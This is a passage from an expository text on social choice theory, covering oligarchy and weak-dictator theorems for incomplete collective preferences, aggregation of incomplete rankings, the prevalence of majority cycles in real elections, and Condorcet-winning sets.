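- Each member has a veto, meaning that whenever she prefers α to β, the group does not prefer β to α.

Weymark instead kept full transitivity and let the collective relation be incomplete. The result is again an oligarchy, but two members with opposite preferences over a pair of alternatives leave it unordered, whereas under Gibbard's conditions they produce a tie.

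One proof covers both results. It first shows that a group G with power over one pair is decisive. Suppose the collective relation ranks x above y whenever all members of G prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Take a third outcome w, and let the members have x ≻ y ≻ w while the others put y above both x and w. The collective relation ranks x above y by assumption and y above w by the weak Pareto principle, so it ranks x above w. The others may rank x and w in any order, and by IIA their view of y doesn't affect the collective ranking of x and w. So the collective relation ranks x above w whenever all members of G do, whatever the others prefer. Similar steps extend this to every pair, which makes G decisive.

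The main proof then has three steps.

1. **Find the smallest decisive set.** The set of all agents is decisive, by the weak Pareto principle. Since there are finitely many agents, we can pick a decisive set G such that no decisive set has fewer members. If G has one member, she is a dictator and we are done.

2. **Construct a profile.** Suppose G has two or more members, and some of them prefer x to y while the rest do not. Introduce a third outcome w and give the agents these preferences:
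   - the members of G who prefer x to y have x ≻ w ≻ y;
   - the other members of G have y ≻ x ≻ w, or have x and y tied above w;
   - the agents outside G prefer w to y, and may put x anywhere.

3. **Derive the contradiction.** Every member of G prefers x to w, so the group does too. Suppose the group also preferred y to x. By transitivity it would prefer y to w. But the only agents who prefer y to w are the members of G in the second line, and everyone else prefers w to y. By IIA and the preliminary fact, those members alone would be decisive. They are fewer than G, which contradicts the choice of G. So the group doesn't prefer y to x.

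A single member who prefers x to y is enough for this argument, so every member has a veto. The proof uses only the transitivity of strict preference. If the collective relation is fully transitive, we can start the third step from the weaker supposition that the group finds y at least as good as x. Since the group prefers x to w, it must still prefer y to w, and the same contradiction follows. Each member then has a stronger veto, because the group can't even find y at least as good as x when one member prefers x to y.

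When two members of the oligarchy disagree about x and y, their vetoes prevent the group from preferring either outcome. If the relation is complete, x and y must therefore be tied. If it is transitive, the vetoes also rule out a tie, so the pair is unordered. If it must be both complete and transitive, the pair would have to be both tied and unordered, which is impossible. The oligarchy can then have only one member, as in Arrow's theorem.

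When the oligarchs all have rankings, the collective relation contains exactly the comparisons on which they all agree. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, define oligarchies as the intersection of their members' relations and show that the same pattern arises when merging other kinds of networks, such as networks of arguments that attack each other or of items that belong together. One set of conditions allows only oligarchies, and a slightly stronger set allows only dictatorships.

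### Tied or unordered

An oligarchy can contain any number of agents, so the theorems allow two people to decide for a whole city. Anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who holds which preference, excludes this because no agent can then have a veto that another lacks. The oligarchy must therefore be the whole group.

Weymark keeps anonymity and replaces the weak Pareto principle with the strong one, in the version that also requires the group to be indifferent when every agent is. Only one rule then remains for each kind of relation.

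In the transitive case, if any agent prefers y to x, her veto stops the group from ranking x at least as high as y. If no agent prefers y to x, every agent ranks x at least as high as y, and the strong Pareto principle requires the group to do so too. The group therefore follows the **strong Pareto rule**, under which x ≽ y holds for the group exactly when it holds for every agent.

In the complete case, any agent who prefers x to y can ensure that the group finds x at least as good as y. If nobody prefers x, the group is indifferent when all agents are indifferent, and prefers y when some agents prefer y and the rest are indifferent. The group therefore finds x at least as good as y unless y dominates x in the strong Pareto sense. This is the **Pareto extension rule**, which Amartya Sen had already characterised in 1970.

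Duddy and Piggins compare the rules on a single profile, which the three friends could have if each of them had a ranking:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Agent 2: b ≻ a ≻ c.
- Agent 3: a ≻ c ≻ b.

| Pair | Agents' preferences | Pareto extension rule | Strong Pareto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | two for a, one for b | tied | unordered |
| b and c | two for b, one for c | tied | unordered |
| a and c | all three for a | a over c | a over c |

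The Pareto extension rule ranks a and b equally, and b and c equally, but a above c. If the friends treat a tie as permission to switch, they could move from a to b and then from b to c, and end up with a house that each of them likes less than the apartment they gave up. They could make the same mistake if the rule left the tied pairs unordered, but then it would not have ranked those homes as equally good.

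Duddy and Piggins prefer Weymark's concession to Gibbard's because they find transitivity a more compelling requirement than completeness. They cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann was writing about individuals, and they think the case for incompleteness is even stronger for groups. The small improvement argument also supports incompleteness. If agents 1 and 2 disagree about two apartments, a discount of one euro on either will rarely end the disagreement, whereas if the group judged the apartments equally good, the discount would make it prefer the cheaper one.

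The two rules may still lead to the same decision. Weymark notes that if no agent is indifferent between any two outcomes, both rules leave the same outcomes undominated for an oligarchy with given members. In the profile above, these are a and b. The choice between the rules therefore matters most when someone relies on the collective relation for more than the list of undominated outcomes, for instance to decide whether b can substitute for a.

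### How much silence to allow

Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ordering many pairs. In the model of random, independent rankings, an oligarchy orders as many pairs on average as a group of the same size would by unanimity, regardless of how many agents are outside the oligarchy. Gibbard objected that giving everyone a veto leads to paralysis, but he also disliked small oligarchies because he thought them undemocratic.

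Even a very weak limit on gaps in the relation implies a dictator when combined with transitivity and Arrow's other conditions. *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Cato, 2018) shows that it is enough to require that, for every profile, the group can compare at least one pair of different outcomes.

Holliday and Kelley give a short explanation. By Weymark's theorem, there is an oligarchy. If it had two members, they could have exactly opposite rankings, and their vetoes would leave every pair unordered. The condition forbids this, so the oligarchy has one member.

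Another possible condition concerns the kind of gap rather than the number. Eliaz and Ok proposed that x and y are genuinely incomparable only if some third outcome is better or worse than one of them and incomparable with the other. They called a relation regular if all its gaps meet this condition. *Incompleteness, regularity, and collective preference* (Cato 2020) proved that requiring the group's relation to be regular also leads to a dictator, and Holliday and Kelley proved this independently. If there are two oligarchs with opposite rankings, the group has no strict preferences, so no third outcome can be better or worse than x or y.

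These theorems are less alarming than they look, because they rest on profiles in which the people with vetoes disagree about everything, like the buyer and seller who care only about the price. Having no collective preference is an accurate description of such a group. The theorems do show that we can't guarantee a minimum of collective preference just by requiring it.

Giving up the Pareto principle doesn't help much either. Holliday and Kelley keep transitivity and IIA and require only that, for any two outcomes, the group ranks the first strictly above the second under some profile. They show that such a rule either always follows unanimous strict preferences, always reverses them or always leaves the pair unordered. An example of the last kind has two agents, i and j. When i is indifferent between two outcomes and j is not, the group adopts j's preference, and otherwise it leaves the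 pair unordered. This rule has little appeal, since it leaves a pair unordered even when both agents have the same strict preference.

### When the agents' own orders have gaps

Everything so far in this section has assumed that each agent can compare every pair. Pini and colleagues drop this assumption too, and distinguish three degrees of power:

- A **strong dictator** is an agent whose order is always the group's order, gaps and ties included.
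- A **dictator** is an agent whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- A **weak dictator** is an agent whose strict preferences the group never reverses. Whenever she prefers α to β, the group either prefers α or finds the pair incomparable.

Having no strong dictator is a very low standard. Suppose the agents are listed in a fixed order, and on each pair of alternatives the group adopts the preference of the first agent who isn't indifferent. The first agent in the order is a dictator, but not a strong one, since others decide the pairs on which she is indifferent.

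The Pareto rule orders two outcomes when all agents agree and leaves them incomparable otherwise. It satisfies IIA and unanimity, and it has no dictator, because an agent's preference is left out of the collective relation if even one other agent doesn't share it. Yet every agent is a weak dictator. If she prefers α to β, the group cannot prefer β to α, because that would require every agent to prefer β.

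Weak dictatorship is often less objectionable than its name suggests. A rule can have only one dictator but any number of weak dictators, and when all agents are weak dictators, each has a veto. This is also true of a rule that leaves every pair unordered, though no agent's preferences affect the result. The worrying case is a rule that ignores most agents and applies the Pareto rule to the rest, so that only those few are weak dictators.

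Pini and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which every rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA, with at least two agents and three outcomes, has at least one weak dictator. The condition is that, for every profile, either all top elements of the collective order (outcomes with none better) are indifferent to one another or all bottom elements (outcomes with none worse) are. A group would meet this condition if it always named one winner, or several winners that it judged equally good, even if it left some lower outcomes incomparable.

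The proof adapts a well-known proof of Arrow's theorem that looks for a pivotal agent. Here is the version in which all bottom elements are indifferent:

1. If every agent puts some outcome b either alone at the top or alone at the bottom, then b ends up at the top or the bottom of the collective order. Otherwise the group would have a ≻ b ≻ c for some a and c. Let every agent move c above a without moving b past either. By IIA the group still has a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and hence a ≻ c, but unanimity requires c ≻ a.
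2. Start with b at the bottom for everyone, so that the group puts it at the bottom too. Let the agents move b to the top one after another. At the end b is at the top for the group, so there is a first agent whose move lifts it off the bottom. She is the pivotal agent.
3. Suppose she prefers a to c. Let her put b between them, with b at the top for the agents who moved earlier and at the bottom for those still to move. All agents compare a with b as they did just before her move, when b was at the bottom, so the group has a ≻ b. All agents compare b with c as they did just after it, when nothing beat b, so the group doesn't have c ≻ b. If the group found c at least as good as a, it would prefer c to b by transitivity, which we have just excluded. So it never reverses her preference for a.

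Repeating the construction with other outcomes in place of b identifies the same agent, so she is a weak dictator on every pair.

The third step needs the assumption about bottom elements, which guarantees that every other outcome is strictly better than b when b is at the bottom. Under the Pareto rule, the first agent to move b from bottom to top makes it incomparable with every other outcome, so b is then both a top element and a bottom element.

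If agents have complete orders, the same assumption leads to a stronger conclusion, that one agent is a full dictator. Weymark's theorem implies that there is an oligarchy. Two oligarchs with opposite rankings would leave all outcomes unordered, so every outcome would be both a top and a bottom element, and no two would be indifferent. The assumption excludes this, so there is only one oligarch. For such agents, requiring an unambiguous top for the group is therefore nearly as restrictive as requiring a complete ranking.

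Pini and colleagues also find that choosing only a set of winners is no easier than ordering all the outcomes, for agents whose preferences may leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable but contain no ties. A weak dictator, here an agent who always has at least one of her own undominated outcomes among the winners, exists if the rule is unanimous and monotonic, or if each outcome can be the only winner and no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences.

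The second result depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose an agent can't compare b and c, and c is the only winner if she votes honestly, but b wins as well if she votes falsely. Pini and colleagues count this as a successful manipulation, although it isn't obvious that she has gained anything. The conclusion is also mild in some cases. If the winners are all the outcomes that at least one agent finds undominated, every agent is a weak dictator, but only in the sense that the winners include an outcome she finds undominated.

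### Five rules and their faults

Before these theorems appeared, Rossi and colleagues had tested five ways of combining partial preferences against conditions like Arrow's. They called a rule fair if it was transitive, satisfied IIA, had no dictator, and met two other conditions, which all five rules meet. The first is freeness, which means that every order of the outcomes results from some set of preferences. The second is the narrow form of monotonicity that max dominance satisfies.

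Three of the rules are versions of the Pareto rule, majority dominance and max dominance that allow for indifferent agents. The other two are Lex, which consults the agents in a fixed order of importance, and Rank, which adds up how many steps an outcome is from each agent's best one. Like other scoring rules, Rank always produces a complete ranking, perhaps with ties.

The last column below applies the later definition of a weak dictator to groups of three or more.

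| Rule | Always transitive | IIA | No dictator | No weak dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Max | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lex | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only Pareto passes on the first three columns, as Rossi and colleagues concluded. They test for a dictator by checking whether the collective order depends on more than one agent, disregarding incomparability. Suppose one agent finds all outcomes incomparable. Under the Pareto rule the group finds them all incomparable too, whatever the others prefer, so its order is identical to hers. Rossi and colleagues don't call her a dictator, because she has imposed no preference on anyone.

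The 2004 sense of "fair" is reasonable, but it leaves out the power to veto. Under the Pareto rule, a single undecided agent can cancel every preference the others share. The rule counts as fair in the 2004 sense partly because that test doesn't check for vetoes. If we include the last column, which covers them, no rule passes every test. Whether this disqualifies the Pareto rule depends on one's view of unanimity. Defenders of unanimity want every agent to have a veto because it protects her from being outvoted.

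### The case for a complete ranking

Allowing the collective relation to be incomplete may only postpone the problem. If the friends can't rank a and b, they still have to live somewhere, so they will sign one of the leases. Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, argue on these grounds that the collective ranking should be complete. Because the group must eventually choose, it will resolve any incompleteness at the top of its ranking. If we imagine it also choosing from every smaller menu, it will resolve the rest.

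Fishburn (1974), in *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom*, had already read Arrow's theorem as requiring that any two outcomes might be the whole menu. He relaxed this requirement because some pairs may never come up for a decision. For example, if a landlord offers b and c only together with a, the friends never need to rank b against c. But Weymark reports that Fishburn found a set of axioms that leads to a dictator even when only certain pairs must be ranked.

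The argument from choice supports less than a complete ranking. If a group's relation is transitive, the group can choose from any finite menu, because some outcome is always undominated. It must still pick one of the undominated outcomes, but its picks from different menus need not form a transitive ranking. In the profile of three rankings above, suppose the friends pick b over a and c over b. They all prefer a to c, so they pick a from that pair. They have now chosen from every pair, but their choices form a cycle. So the need to choose may justify completeness, but transitivity requires a separate argument.

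Puppe and Tasnádi's formal results show what happens if we insist on both while letting agents leave pairs unranked. In their model each agent submits a strict order that may have gaps, and the group must produce a ranking with no gaps or ties. They distinguish two versions of independence:

- **Strong IIA:** the group's ranking of a and b depends only on which agents prefer a to b.
- **IIA:** the group's ranking of a and b depends only on which agents prefer a to b and which prefer b to a.

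Strong IIA treats an agent who has left the pair blank like one who prefers b. The weaker version distinguishes between them, and Puppe and Tasnádi consider it more appropriate. The two versions are equivalent if no agent leaves a pair blank.

A dictatorship always satisfies independence when ballots are complete, which is why Arrow's theorem leaves it as the one remaining possibility, but it fails when ballots can have gaps. Suppose the dictator submits a blank ballot. The group must still produce a ranking, which we can label a ≻ b ≻ c. Now suppose she reports only the preference c ≻ a, and the other ballots stay the same. No voter's comparison of a with b or of b with c has changed, so under either version of IIA the group still has a ≻ b and b ≻ c. By transitivity it ranks a above c, which contradicts her being a dictator, since she prefers c to a.

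We can reach the same contradiction without a dictator. Let every agent submit a blank ballot, and suppose again that the group ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. Then let every agent report c ≻ a and nothing else. By IIA, the group still ranks a ≻ b and b ≻ c, so transitivity requires a ≻ c, but the weak Pareto principle requires c ≻ a. So if agents may leave anything blank, no rule can satisfy the weak Pareto principle and IIA and always produce a complete ranking. The group has to fill the blanks by some convention, but IIA requires it to fill each pair separately, and transitivity doesn't allow that.

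In some settings, certain combinations of ballots cannot occur, for example because some voters always know all the candidates. The weaker IIA may then allow a rule without a dictator. Puppe and Tasnádi construct such a rule for two agents and three outcomes, defined for all pairs of complete rankings and seven profiles with blanks. It satisfies the weak Pareto principle and IIA, but it behaves oddly. When agent 1 reports only b ≻ c and agent 2 only b ≻ a, the group ranks c first, b second and a third. If agent 2 then adds c at the top of her list, c drops to second place.

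To exclude such rules, Puppe and Tasnádi add a condition called information monotonicity. If the group ranks a above b, and one agent adds comparisons to her ballot so that she also ranks a above b, the group must not reverse its ranking of the two. They show that the rule must be dictatorial, as long as all profiles of complete rankings can occur and any agent can rank any pair she has left uncompared in either order.

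The proof uses Arrow's theorem, which implies that some agent h is a dictator when all ballots are complete. Suppose that on some incomplete profile h prefers a to b but the group ranks b above a. Let every agent who left this pair blank fill it in with b ≻ a. These additions agree with the group's ranking, so b stays above a. Then let everyone complete the rest of their ballots. By IIA, the group still ranks b above a. But h prefers a to b and all ballots are now complete, which contradicts h being a dictator on complete ballots.

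One can weaken independence further by applying it only to pairs that every agent has compared. A dictator can satisfy this version if she always fills her own gaps in the same way. But the proof above still works, because it uses IIA only after every agent has compared a and b. Even this weakest version of independence therefore leads back to Arrow's result.

A better result is possible if agents' preferences have enough in common. Suppose the number of agents is odd and the outcomes lie on a scale, such as homes from cheap to expensive. Suppose also that we can complete every ballot to a ranking that has a favourite point on the scale and places outcomes lower the further they are from it on either side. Puppe and Tasnádi complete the ballots by a fixed procedure that produces such rankings, and then decide each pair by majority. The collective ranking is complete and transitive, because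 majorities don't cycle when ballots have this form. The rule treats all agents alike and satisfies the weak Pareto principle, information monotonicity and the weakest version of independence.

The procedure for filling in blanks can decide the result, however. Let a be a cheap home, b a mid-priced one and c an expensive one, and suppose the ballots are these:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b, with c left blank.
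- Agent 2: c ≻ b, with a left blank.
- Agent 3: b ≻ a, with c left blank.

Agents 1 and 2 each have only one completion of the required kind, a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a respectively. Agent 3's ballot has three. If the procedure completes it as b ≻ a ≻ c or b ≻ c ≻ a, b beats both other homes by two votes to one. If the procedure completes it as c ≻ b ≻ a, c beats both others by the same margin. The expensive home may therefore win because of how the procedure completed agent 3's ballot, even though she said nothing about that home. The group gets a complete ranking, but the procedure's designer has determined part of it.

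More generally, it matters which agents can evaluate which outcomes. *Aggregating Incomplete Rankings* (Okumura, 2024) considers agents who rank only the outcomes they can evaluate. It derives exact conditions on who evaluates what for there to be rules with various combinations of desirable properties. *Testing a Graph-Theoretic Condition for Aggregating Incomplete Rankings* (Okumura, 2026) studies how to check a key condition from this work efficiently. An organiser who assigns reviewers to papers or judges to contestants could apply such a test before collecting rankings, and change the assignments if the condition fails.

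## How often majority dominance forms a cycle, and what can be chosen then

When neither of two outcomes dominates the other, no majority objects to the group picking either one. A cycle is more troublesome, because every outcome in it has a majority against it. Three agents are enough to produce one, as in Condorcet's profile:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Agent 2: b ≻ c ≻ a.
- Agent 3: c ≻ a ≻ b.

Agents 1 and 3 prefer a to b, agents 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and agents 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each outcome loses one comparison by two votes to one, so none is majority optimal. All three are Pareto optimal, because each is some agent's favourite and nothing can Pareto dominate a favourite.

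This profile is a counterexample to the claim by Rossi and colleagues that majority optimal outcomes always exist. It can arise in their own model, where outcomes are combinations of features, for example when three guests choose only a main course and rank fish, beef and pasta as the agents above rank a, b and c. The claim also fails for max dominance, which agrees with majority dominance when every agent has a ranking. We therefore have to check each profile for a majority optimal outcome, which can take a lot of computation when outcomes combine many features.

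### Every pattern of majorities is possible

Majority dominance can also form cycles of more than three outcomes. For any finite set of outcomes, we can choose a winner or a tie for each pair, and some profile of rankings will produce exactly those majority results. McGarvey proved this in 1953, as Shelah recounts in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*.

The construction adds two agents for each pair in which some x should beat some y. If the other outcomes are z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, the two agents have these rankings:

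- x ≻ y ≻ z₁ ≻ z₂ ≻ … ≻ zₖ
- zₖ ≻ … ≻ z₂ ≻ z₁ ≻ x ≻ y

Two agents both prefer x to y and disagree about every other pair of alternatives. Together they add two to the margin of x over y and leave all other margins unchanged. If we add two such agents for every pair that shouldn't tie, the intended winner of each of these pairs leads by exactly two votes.

With n outcomes and no ties, the construction takes n(n − 1) agents, so a cycle of three takes six, twice as many as Condorcet's profile. Shelah reports that later constructions reduced the number to the order of n/log n, the lowest possible order. The theorem means that we can't infer anything about the pattern of majorities from every agent's being consistent, but it doesn't establish which patterns are likely.

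### If all rankings were equally likely

The traditional way to estimate the chance of a cycle is to assume that agents choose their rankings independently and at random. With three outcomes and three agents, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles, and we can count the cyclic ones.

With three agents, a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a needs at least two votes for each comparison, or six in all. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons, so each agent must agree with exactly two. Only a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b do so, and each comparison gets two votes only if each of these rankings occurs once. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign them to the agents. The opposite cycle adds six more profiles, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216 = 1/18, or about 5.6%.

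The probability rises as the group grows, but not by much. In a very large group, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a approximately follow a joint normal distribution, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. If they were independent, all three would have the same sign a quarter of the time. But an agent who prefers a to b and b to c can't also prefer c to a, so any two of the three comparisons have a correlation of −1/3. This lowers the limit to

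1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Under this model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of outcomes grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by dividing the outcomes into separate small groups. With three agents, 30 outcomes can be divided into ten groups of three, each with a 1/18 chance of a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least about 44%, and with 300 outcomes it is over 99%. Such a cycle may be far down the collective order, below a Condorcet winner.

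The model is unrealistic because it makes every comparison a toss-up. Among a million agents, a typical margin would be about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of one percent. A preference of 51% to 49% gives a margin of 20,000, which random variation would almost never reverse. Barbaro and Kurella tested the assumption in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), using surveys from 253 national elections. For 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, they rejected the hypothesis that voters were equally likely to rank that party or candidate in any position.

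### Cycles in real elections

Ranked ballots allow a more direct check. *BallotRank* (2026) looks for Condorcet winners in elections from the United States and Scotland and in polls from a free online voting service. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) does so in a database of 1,171 ranked-ballot elections, most of which filled several seats. The table adds Barbaro and Kurella's surveys.

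| Data | Number of contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Database of ranked-ballot elections | 1,171 | 13 (1.1%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 (26%) |
| Surveys on national elections | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |

The 26% figure for the online polls stands out, but a missing Condorcet winner doesn't always mean a cycle. Two outcomes may tie for first place, which happens easily when only a few people vote. The share of these polls with a cycle at the top is therefore at most 26%, and may be much lower.

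*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) analyses a majority cycle in a real election in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 votes to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson. The only earlier documented cycle among hundreds of ranked-choice elections was in the 2021 council race in Minneapolis, where the two versions of Minimax elect different candidates. Voters there couldn't rank all five candidates, and the cycle might have disappeared if they could have.

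Barbaro and Kurella avoided short ballots by using surveys taken after elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into orders, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated parties last. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Including cycles below the winner, they found only five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

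Barbaro and Kurella report that Desai and Kalandrakis found fewer Condorcet winners in a study of 196 parliamentary elections. Most of the elections had no party that strictly beat all the others (a majority optimum), but every election had at least one party that no other party beat (a majority optimal outcome).

These studies use margin dominance. Majority dominance implies margin dominance, so any majority dominance cycle in the same ballots is also a margin dominance cycle, and the studies can't have missed one by using the weaker test.

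Election data may also have missed cycles because they cover only the options that reached the ballot. Suppose three agents must divide 100 euros, and each wants as much as possible. Two of them prefer (0, 60, 40) to (60, 40, 0), two prefer (40, 0, 60) to (0, 60, 40), and two prefer (60, 40, 0) to (40, 0, 60). A majority can improve on any division by taking money from one agent and sharing it between the other two, so no division is majority optimal, although every division is Pareto optimal. Elections between a few established parties are therefore weak evidence of how often such cycles arise when a parliament can amend a budget line by line.

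### Preferences that rule out cycles

Cycles can't occur if the agents' preferences have a suitable structure. The best-known example is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. Each agent has a favourite on a scale, such as homes ordered by rent, and on each side of it ranks outcomes lower the further away they are. Rankings in Puppe and Tasnádi's procedure have this form.

If the number of agents is odd and we line them up by the rent of their favourite homes, the middle agent's favourite, x, beats every other home. If y costs more than x, then everyone whose favourite costs no more than x prefers x to y, and they are more than half of the group. The same argument works if y is cheaper. Condorcet's profile isn't single-peaked in any order, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one of three outcomes last, but in his profile each outcome is last for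 someone.

Sen's value restriction is more general. It requires that any three outcomes include one that no agent ranks first of the three, one that no agent ranks second, or one that no agent ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it, and so do the preferences of voters who all rank a polarising candidate either first or last.

If every agent has a ranking, value restriction makes majority dominance transitive. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, but a doesn't beat c. Then more than half of the agents prefer a to b, more than half prefer b to c, and at least half prefer c to a. Any two of these groups share a member, so someone has a ≻ b ≻ c, someone has b ≻ c ≻ a and someone has c ≻ a ≻ b. Each outcome then occurs in each place, which value restriction forbids.

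Large electorates rarely satisfy such a condition exactly, since almost every possible ranking has some supporters. But a cycle also requires certain rankings to be more common than their reverses. If a beats b and b beats c, the votes for a over b and for b over c add up to more than the number of agents. An agent with a ≻ b ≻ c contributes two of these votes, one with c ≻ b ≻ a contributes none, and all others contribute one, so more agents must have a ≻ b ≻ c than c ≻ b ≻ a. If c also beats a, completing the cycle, the same argument shows that b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b must each outnumber their reverses too.

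One of those three rankings puts the centre party last, and its reverse puts the centre party first. Since few voters rank the centre last, this condition is hard to meet. Barbaro and Kurella's closest case is the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Because D66 also beat GroenLinks, reversing both of these narrow results would have created a cycle. But the only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks ≻ VVD ≻ D66, which only 50 respondents had. Fewer than 20% ranked D66 last among the three parties.

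### Value restriction when agents leave gaps

If agents find some pairs incomparable, majority dominance can fail to be transitive because of a gap as well as a cycle. Pini and colleagues give two conditions that prevent both.

The first theorem requires value restriction to hold in every profile we can obtain by completing the agents' orders into rankings. The overlap argument shows why this is enough to make majority dominance transitive. Suppose alternative a majority-dominates b and b majority-dominates c, but a doesn't majority-dominate c. Then at least half of the agents don't prefer a to c. One of them prefers a to b, and we can complete her order to c ≻ a ≻ b. Another prefers b to c, and we can complete his order to b ≻ c ≻ a. A third agent belongs to both majorities and already has a ≻ b ≻ c, so this completion violates value restriction.

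The earlier group of three that left a and c unordered fails the condition because one of its nine completions is Condorcet's profile. The condition also fails whenever three agents can't compare any two of the same three outcomes, because their completed orders can form a cycle, which violates value restriction whatever the other agents prefer. The theorem is therefore most useful when few pairs are incomparable.

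The second theorem applies to agents who compare very little. No agent may rank three outcomes in a chain x ≻ y ≻ z. An agent may still order just two of the three, or place one above two that she can't compare. Agents may instead place one outcome below two they can't compare, but Pini and colleagues don't allow both patterns in the same profile. The condition holds if each agent names a favourite and compares nothing else.

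Majority dominance then contains no chains either, so it has no cycles and is trivially transitive. In any such chain, a would dominate b and b would dominate c, so some agent would belong to both majorities and her own preferences would contain the forbidden chain. This argument doesn't use the ban on mixing the two patterns, so the theorem holds without that ban.

### Choosing from a cycle

A group that finds a cycle still has to choose. Voting on the outcomes one after another always gives a result, but in Condorcet's profile the result depends on the order, so whoever sets the order can pick the home. If the friends first vote between a and b and then put the winner against c, they get c. Starting with b and c leads to a, and starting with a and c leads to b.

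The friends could also require a larger majority. An agent can agree with at most k − 1 of the k comparisons in a cycle, so on average a comparison has the support of at most (k − 1)/k of the group. With three outcomes, requiring more than two thirds therefore prevents cycles and guarantees an undominated outcome. With ten outcomes, the same guarantee requires more than 90%, which is close to unanimity. Like unanimity, a larger majority requirement leaves many pairs unordered. In Condorcet's profile, for example, all three outcomes would be undominated.

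A third approach is to keep ordinary majorities and choose a set of outcomes instead of a single one. The **top cycle** is the smallest non-empty set whose members each beat every outcome outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. If the friends add a fourth home, d, which all of them rank last, the top cycle consists of a, b and c.

The top cycle is the smallest nonempty set of outcomes whose members all beat every outcome outside it. There is only one such set. If two sets both beat everything outside them and neither contained the other, each would have a member outside the other, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. When there are no ties, we can find the top cycle by starting with the outcome that beats the most others and repeatedly adding any outcome that beats one already in the set.

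The top cycle narrows the choice only if some outcomes lose to all its members. McGarvey's theorem implies that it can contain every outcome. It can even contain an outcome that another member Pareto dominates. Smaller sets, such as the uncovered set, exclude such outcomes.

### Small sets that no majority would replace

Some groups can keep several outcomes, for example when they elect a committee or draw up a shortlist. For such cases, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proposed the **Condorcet-winning set** in 2011. A set of outcomes is Condorcet-winning if there is no outcome outside it that more than half of the agents prefer to every member. In Condorcet's profile, any two outcomes form such a set. If the friends keep a and b, for example, only agent 3 prefers c to both.

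Members of such a set don't each have to beat every outsider, because different agents can be satisfied with different members, so the sets can be small. Some outcome always beats or ties with at least half of the others, so we can put it in the set, discard the outcomes it beats or ties with, and repeat with those that remain. For a thousand outcomes, this gives a set of at most ten.

That bound still grows with the number of outcomes. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that six are always enough, however many outcomes and agents there are. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, reduced this to five. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof, which has three steps:

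1. **Find a lottery.** Take a lottery over the outcomes, and call an outcome "high" for an agent if she prefers it to a random draw with a probability of more than 67%. A fixed-point theorem shows that, for some lottery, every outcome is high for at most 33% of the agents.
2. **Draw the set.** Draw five outcomes from this lottery, allowing repeats. A draw satisfies an agent if every outcome she likes better is high for her, which has a probability of at least 33%. All five draws fail to satisfy her with a probability of at most 0.67⁵, or about 13.5%. Some set of at most five outcomes therefore leaves at most 13.5% of the agents unsatisfied.
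3. **Count the objectors.** If an agent prefers an outsider to the whole set, either the set leaves her unsatisfied or the outsider is high for her. At most 13.5% + 33% = 46.5% of the agents can be in this position, which is less than half.

With four draws, the best bound from this argument is about 53%, so the argument can't show that four are enough. Some profiles have no Condorcet-winning set of two. The number needed in the worst case is therefore three, four or five. In *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, Colinot and Newman (2026) still listed the exact number as open in September 2026, along with a conjecture that it is three. They also proved the problem equivalent to one about directed graphs. A single profile in which no three outcomes are enough would refute the conjecture, and Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding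 one as an unsolved problem.

A smaller set can be enough when preferences have more structure. Suppose agents and outcomes are points in a plane, and each agent prefers outcomes at a shorter straight-line distance. Then, according to *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026), there are always four outcomes such that no other outcome is better than all four for a majority of the agents. Larger sets can also give a stronger guarantee. For any k, there is a set of at most k outcomes such that no other outcome is better than all of them for more than about 4.91/k of the agents. With 20 outcomes, this is less than a quarter.

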